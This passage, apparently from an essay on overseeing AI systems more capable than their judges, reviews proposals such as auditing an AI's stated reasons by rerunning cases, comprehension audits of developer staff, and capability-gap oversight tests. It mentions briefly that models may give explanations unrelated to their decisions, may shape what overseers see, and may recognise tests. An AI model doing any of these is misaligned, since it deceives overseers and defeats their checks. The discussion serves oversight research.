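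A judge who cannot evaluate a model of air pollution can still notice that an agency never answered a serious objection. But somebody has to raise the objection, and in these cases companies and campaign groups hire scientists to do it. Reviewing procedure still depends on peers of the agency's experts, but the judges don't have to be those peers.

It also has a weakness, which Caputo concedes. Judges see what experts say they did, which may differ from what they did, and experienced agencies learn to write records that will survive review. An AI system could be even better at this, since language models can produce plausible explanations that had nothing to do with their decisions. The paperwork is also burdensome. In Caputo's example, changing one number in the US limit on fine particles in the air took three years, drew 700,000 comments and required a 200-page explanation.

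Caputo suggests testing an AI system's explanations against its behaviour in similar cases. If a system refuses someone a benefit and gives a missing document as the reason, an auditor can add the document and run the case again. If the system still refuses, the stated reason was false or incomplete. Courts can't rerun a human official's decision this way, so reviewing reasons is more promising for AI than for people, at least for decisions that an auditor can easily rerun.

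Under Caputo's plan, judges would defer to a government agency's use of AI only if the agency had audited the system against set standards. Caputo admits that the plan fails if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the systems' complexity. The plan also moves the court's trust from the agency to the auditors, so it would matter a great deal who chose and paid them, and which models they used.

### Testing whether people still understand the work

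In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose examining the developer's staff instead of the AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change in how the company trains its models, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, they explain without using AI what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Each important aspect must be understood by at least one of them. They do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

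If the group fails, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the staff understand that work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. To avoid scapegoating, the company must not punish individuals for a failure.

A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If staff fail to understand a share *f* of their projects, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

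1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits will find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same confidence. Both figures assume that auditors never overlook a gap in understanding. If they overlooked half of these gaps, 17 audits would still find a failure about 90% of the time in the first case.

Bodkin and colleagues present some evidence that human reviewers are already giving each line of code less attention. They studied code review at 224 organisations with public AI projects. By June 2026, changes that showed signs of AI use received only 36% as many human review comments per line as changes had in early 2024, before coding agents were common. Other changes received 46% as many. Reviewers may be working as hard as before, because the typical regular contributor now submits almost three times as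 much code. Leading AI companies may review their private code differently.

Comprehension audits partly avoid the need to find a peer, because experienced researchers can question other researchers. If AI systems outgrow their developers, more teams should fail the audit, and the company would have to slow down or stop. The scheme is meant to work this way, but a company would most want an easier test when its teams are likely to fail. Bodkin and colleagues recognise this pressure, and they also recognise that auditors may hesitate to fail a company that gives them income or access. They recommend mandatory audits by auditors the company does not choose.

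People can understand an account and still be misled by it. Staff who learn about a project from the AI system that carried it out may repeat its explanation fluently without knowing what it left out. Even doctors made different treatment choices when McNeil and colleagues reworded the same survival figures. Nobody has piloted comprehension audits, which would test whether teams understand a project. A pilot could plant flaws in AI-written projects and check whether teams that pass the audit find more of them than teams that fail.

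### Whether the gap is too large for the comparison

No court, regulator or patient has ever had to judge an expert who was better than every human at the job. A critic could reasonably conclude that lessons from auditors and juries will not apply to an AI system with that level of ability, because in every human case the experts and their judges had similar minds and someone else could have done the expert's work.

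One reply is that some human institutions already help judges who cannot follow the details. A juror who knows no chemistry understands about as little of a good chemist's reasoning as of a brilliant one's, so a more capable expert need not leave the juror more confused. Randomised drug trials and measured error rates for fingerprint examiners help such judges because nobody has to follow the expert's reasoning to use the results.

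The reply is sound for safeguards that depend on outcomes, but weaker for those that depend on other experts. Justice Stevens could defer to the agency partly because scientists on the other side would have protested at an obvious mistake. If a system were more capable than every human, nobody could catch its mistakes in this way, except perhaps another AI with some of the same blind spots. A more capable system may also be better at influencing what the judge sees, which would leave the juror worse off even if the juror understood nothing to begin with. Outcomes also help little when a decision can't be reversed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control such a decision only if they can stop it beforehand.

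In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, oversight succeeded less often as the capability gap between the overseen model and its overseer grew. Researchers could run similar tests on each safeguard in the table, using tasks with known answers and progressively weaker judges, to estimate how large the gap can get before each safeguard fails. These estimates could be too optimistic if the system being tested recognised the tests.
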